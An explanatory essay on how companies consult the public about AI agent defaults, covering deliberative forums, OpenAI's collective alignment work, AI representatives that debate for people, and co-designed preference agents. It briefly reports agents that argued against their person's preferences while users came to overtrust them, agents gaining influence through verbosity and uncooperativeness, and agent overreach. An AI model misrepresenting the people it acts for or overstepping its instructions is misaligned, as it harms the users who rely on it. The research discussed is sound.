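Participants agree too easily when a question involves no trade-off. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents representing simulated people drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and 916 of the resulting policies required human approval for some actions. The agents then had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, which produced more varied outcomes.

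Next, the company should survey Hindi speakers separately, because a national sample in India includes many people who never write in Hindi. It should also ask people about receiving such messages, since the recipient may feel insulted by a *tum* that software chose. Discussion helps users give considered answers, because they may not think of the recipient until someone else does.

The designers can then write a default:

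*Before the first Hindi message to a new person, ask the user which form to use. Save the answer for that person only. If the user doesn't answer, use "aap". Never choose a form from the user's location.*

The forum's published finding doesn't cover how long the agent should remember an answer or what it should do if the user doesn't answer. The formal *aap* seems the safer fallback, because a sister will mind being addressed too formally less than a landlord will mind being addressed too familiarly, but Hindi speakers should make the final decision. Ordinary software can hold the message until the user answers, but using the chosen form correctly throughout the message depends on the model.

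The company also has to test whether the rule works. It could randomly assign users to either the rule or an agent that infers the form from old messages, then count how often each version gets the form wrong. If inferring gets it wrong for 10% of new recipients and asking gets it wrong for 5%, the company needs about 430 users in each group, with one new recipient each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also count how many people turn the question off, since some will prefer to correct an occasional mistake.

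If the two versions turn out to be equally accurate, the company still can't conclude that inference is fine, because people may object to an agent that studies their family messages even if it guesses correctly. The company would have to show them the new figures and ask again.

Finally, the company should publish the rule, the test results and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives, so that participants can check what it did with their views. For example, it might explain that the agent will ask before first messages but not before every message, because users in the test had stopped reading the question.

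### What followed Meta's forums

Meta has run public forums since 2022, working with Stanford's lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public policy. Democracy Technologies notes that mostly governments and civil society organisations use such methods. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, knew of no company that had used this model before.

The 2023 forum on chatbots asked, among other things, what principles should guide how they offer guidance and advice. That is a good subject for a discussion of values, but the answers could support many different designs. Meta held a forum on AI agents in 2024, in Nigeria, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India and South Africa. In November 2025, the forum on AI glasses and other wearables put more specific choices to its 319 US participants. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published these results in June 2026:

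| What AI glasses should do | Support before | Support after | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture only when the user directs it | 72.5% | 85.5% | 3.4% |
| Work out what to capture, then ask permission | 41.3% | 46.0% | 32.9% |
| Process everything and capture without involving the user | 18.2% | 16.0% | 72.7% |

A designer can apply the first row directly by setting the glasses to capture nothing by default until the user tells them to. The second row shows that a finding about one product may not apply to another. Having final approval made participants in the agents forum more open to risky tasks, but fewer than half of the US wearables participants wanted glasses that ask permission. The rest may have preferred to start each recording themselves because a prompt interrupts whatever they are looking at.

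Much of the 13-point rise in the first row may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time rather than changing sides. The share who had no opinion or gave no answer fell by 8.1 percentage points, while opposition fell by 5.1.

The published comparison between forum participants and the control group covers only their starting views, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from deliberation. The report also gives a 9.7-point fall since 2023 in the share of US participants who see AI as positive for their lives, but the figures beside it, 54.4% and 47.2%, differ by 7.2 points.

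The lab's report says the forum gives companies a chance to keep AI "human-centered". It does not name any product that Meta changed because of the forum.

Likewise, neither Meta nor the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab names a product change that followed the 2025 forum on agents in their accounts of it. The lab quotes Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, who said participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", and a company has little reason to make changes when feedback confirms its existing priorities.

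Companies often change a setting without explaining why, so the lack of a documented change is weak evidence that the forum had no effect. A feature that matches what participants wanted would not prove an effect either. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, requires the user to confirm every purchase, much as participants wanted, but OpenAI was not one of the six companies.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the public

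In an earlier approach, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered about 1,000 people to draft a "constitution", a set of principles for an AI model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*. Anthis and colleagues cite this work as a way to train models on the values of a chosen population. Public opinion can affect a model's behaviour more directly this way than through a forum report, because the principles can be used in training. But a principle such as "respect privacy" still wouldn't be enough for an agent to decide whether to mention a user's blood test to their sister.

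OpenAI has documented most clearly how public opinion shaped its rules. Its Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in the February 2025 version, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that followed in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices.

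OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from support for the Model Spec.

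OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read the answers of a million people. OpenAI did not take the final proposals from either method back to the participants.

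OpenAI adopted some proposals and refused or postponed others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed to do more research and product work.

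About seven weeks later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults. He presented this as treating adult users like adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). The timing doesn't show that the consultation led to the decision, since OpenAI also had commercial reasons to give adults what they wanted. The support OpenAI had measured was also a poor guide because, by its own account, participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent.

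Staff still make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but proposals also arise from internal problems, safety policy and new products.

With agents, what the user gets can also differ from the Model Spec. The 2026 account lists guidance on side effects, such as minimising irreversible actions and avoiding unpleasant surprises, but notes that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product. Even if the public wrote that guidance, the model could fail to follow it, and a spending cap in the payment software would need a separate decision by the product team.

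### AI representatives that deliberate for people

Deliberation takes hours, and companies make far more decisions than any group of volunteers could discuss. Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore tested whether an AI agent could take a person's place. They recruited 746 people in the United States and had each of them try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety:

- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
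- **AI representative:** an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a debate with other agents.
- **Single model:** one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using mock interviews for the other views.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single model.

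Anthis and colleagues report that representatives recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion. In a questionnaire after each process, direct discussion scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single model and the representative scored 0.26 above it (0.26 / 0.38 = 68%). The representative recovered less of the gap on the other satisfaction measures, about 58% when participants compared all three processes at the end and about 40% in ratings during the process. It did best on fairness, at 82%.

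Direct discussion in this experiment also included no other people. Participants split evenly when asked to compare a representative with a discussion among humans, but they had not tried the latter. Some felt they had lost control, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

Simulations suggest that this participant's worry is reasonable. In 6,000 debates between agents running on Google's Gemini models, having a representative in the group moved the final budget 6.2 percentage points closer to the simulated person's wishes. Each extra ten words per message moved it another 0.36 points closer. At that rate, an agent told to write 100 words instead of five would move the budget about 3.4 points closer, more than half the average effect of having a representative. Agents also gained influence by being less cooperative, stating their preferences in numbers, or speaking later in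 each round.

People who know how to instruct an agent could thus get more say than people who don't. In the experiment with real participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. A company could give every agent the same word limit and randomize the speaking order, though Anthis and colleagues have not yet tested how these measures would affect the outcome.

Representatives could be useful where a company can't share relevant information with the public. For example, they could see confidential fraud figures before arguing about a spending limit. But the people they represent couldn't see those figures, and so would have trouble judging whether their representatives had argued well.

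Skipping the interviews and simulating the public from old survey data is riskier. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated citizens with a real deliberative poll from 2017, which asked South Koreans whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from participants' first survey answers. Among agents that took a side, initial support for resuming ranged from 28.7% to 89.0% depending on the model, compared with 57.0% in the real panel. After a simulated debate, support was below half for every model but 59.2% in the real panel, so a company relying on the simulation would have reported the opposite of the real panel's decision.

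### Helping to design an agent can raise trust too far

Companies can also let users help design the agents that act for them. A traveller could correct a profile that says "prefers direct flights, dislikes early mornings", try the agent on a few bookings and adjust it until it chooses well. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) tested a similar process with 12 people in Britain, using decisions about household energy.

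A language model drafted a description of each participant from a survey, and the participant corrected it in an interview. Participants then answered three questions and compared their answers with their agent's. If the answers differed too much, Fell updated the description and ran the question again. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

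Fell then asked the people and their agents a new set of questions separately. Some agents agreed with their person on the direction of every answer, and others on almost none. The agents never chose the neutral option, although people sometimes did. One question was whether to slow electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its person disagreed on this, the agent was in favour and the person against. People thought about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents' explanations focused on the benefits for the electricity grid.

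Participants couldn't notice this pattern because they saw only their own agent, mostly after Fell had corrected its mistakes, and didn't see the results of the second test. Some also decided that the agent's answer was better than their own and changed theirs to be closer to it. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine" because taking part makes people more confident in the agent without making it reliable on new questions.

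Twelve people are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The topics were also unfamiliar, so participants might have answered differently on another day even without an agent. But if such changes were the whole explanation, the disagreements about car charging should have gone in both directions.

Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues generally agreed that their AI agent had represented them accurately, but the same kind of evidence proved misleading in Fell's study. A company should check a traveller's agent on, say, ten flight choices that it did not use to adjust the profile, and show the traveller how many the agent got right. It should also be careful about advertising a default as "designed with the public", since customers may think this means the default works.

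### Who chooses the questions and who has to act

Critics object that the sponsor controls the agenda. The 2025 forum took up what the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab called "complex questions the AI industry is considering", and OpenAI chose the prompts that its participants ranked. A company might ask when its agent should request approval but not whether the company may earn commissions on what the agent recommends. Outside experts can check a briefing for balance, as they did for the 2025 forum, but that doesn't address questions the sponsor left out.

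Fell cites earlier research on "participation washing", in which a consultation appears to give people real influence but brings them few of its benefits. Companies can answer that they know which decisions they face, and that asking about decisions they can't make would waste everyone's time. That justifies letting companies propose some of the questions, and participants could supply the rest. The Stanford platform already has participants write and rank questions for the experts, and the organisers could put the most popular ones on the next forum's agenda.

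A second objection is that companies do not have to follow the result. OpenAI refused to allow tailored political content even though many participants wanted it. The refusal was defensible because participants had judged single answers and could not see how millions of personalised messages might affect an election. A binding vote would have forced OpenAI to allow such content despite that risk. But a company that is free to refuse can also reject a proposal because it would reduce sales, and give a more respectable reason. As a reasonable compromise, companies could promise, before the forum starts, to respond to every proposal that wins majority support and to give the evidence behind each refusal.

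Majorities can also overlook the people most affected. By the end of the wearables forum, 72.7% of US participants opposed glasses that process everything and capture on their own. But participants also recognised that such glasses could help people with disabilities, who would otherwise have to keep granting permission. If, for illustration, 3% of the 319 participants were blind or had very poor sight, that would be about ten people, and even if they all agreed, they would barely affect the result.

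A default can accommodate both groups better than a ban. Meta could leave continuous processing off by default and let a blind user switch it on. This doesn't resolve the concerns of bystanders, whom the glasses may record either way, or of the traveller's sister when an agent texts her. Companies should therefore consult disabled users separately from people who receive agents' messages, and explain how they weighed a serious harm to a few people against a small convenience for many.

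After deliberating, only 23.9% of the wearables participants supported letting companies decide how people may use AI glasses in public, while 38.9% supported letting governments decide and 67.9% supported letting people decide for themselves.

### Independent assemblies and ordinary laws

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people to study an issue and make recommendations. If a public body or charity runs it, the organisers can put commissions on the agenda and call witnesses whom the companies would not have chosen. A public committee ran the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors, and participants had a single decision to consider. An assembly on AI agents could similarly consider whether agents should have a legal duty of loyalty, a question no company can settle for its competitors.

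Assemblies also have drawbacks. They cost money, and an agent's settings may change several times before the members finish. They have little access to a company's internal data, and a government can ignore their advice as easily as a company can. They are better suited to lasting questions, such as who pays for an agent's mistakes, than to the wording of a prompt.

Of these options, only legislation binds companies that don't want to take part. The EU's disclosure rule for AI systems, for example, applies whatever the results of a company's own consultations, although people in the 2025 forum's two countries can't rely on it at home.

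Passing such laws is difficult. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have required safeguards for minors who use AI companion chatbots. Altman announced the erotica plan less than 24 hours later, according to a press release from the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Bauer-Kahan supported the bill, so the release is not neutral. Still, it illustrates that companies can influence a law before it is enacted, much as they influence a forum's agenda.

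Legislators also can't specify every default. A law could require refunds when an agent ignores a clear instruction, but leave companies to consult users on whether a $20 purchase needs a confirmation prompt. If a company then chose badly, its customers would at least have a remedy.

### What only a test can settle

People can say whether they want glasses to record only on command, but they can't tell from a briefing whether glasses that appear to be off have stopped recording. Deliberation does little to change this. Among the US wearables participants, the share who could define an AI "hallucination" rose from 38.4% to 55.0%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%.

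Users' impressions of a control are not enough either, since Yan's participants reported high control even under the design that blocked the least overreach.

Testing, in turn, can't determine what matters to people. Suppose approval prompts stop 60% of unwanted actions, and a reviewing model stops 70% with fewer interruptions but sends screenshots of the user's browser to the company. An experiment can't establish whether the extra protection is worth that loss of privacy. Forum participants could consider that question if they get the measured figures, not just a promise that the review is "safe".

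The company should therefore test the controls before it consults the public, and again after making the public's choice the default. It doesn't need a new forum each time it consults people. The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people around the world every other month, and its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. A company could use a survey like that to check whether people still accept a default after its failure rate is known, and keep full deliberation for choices that people need time to understand.
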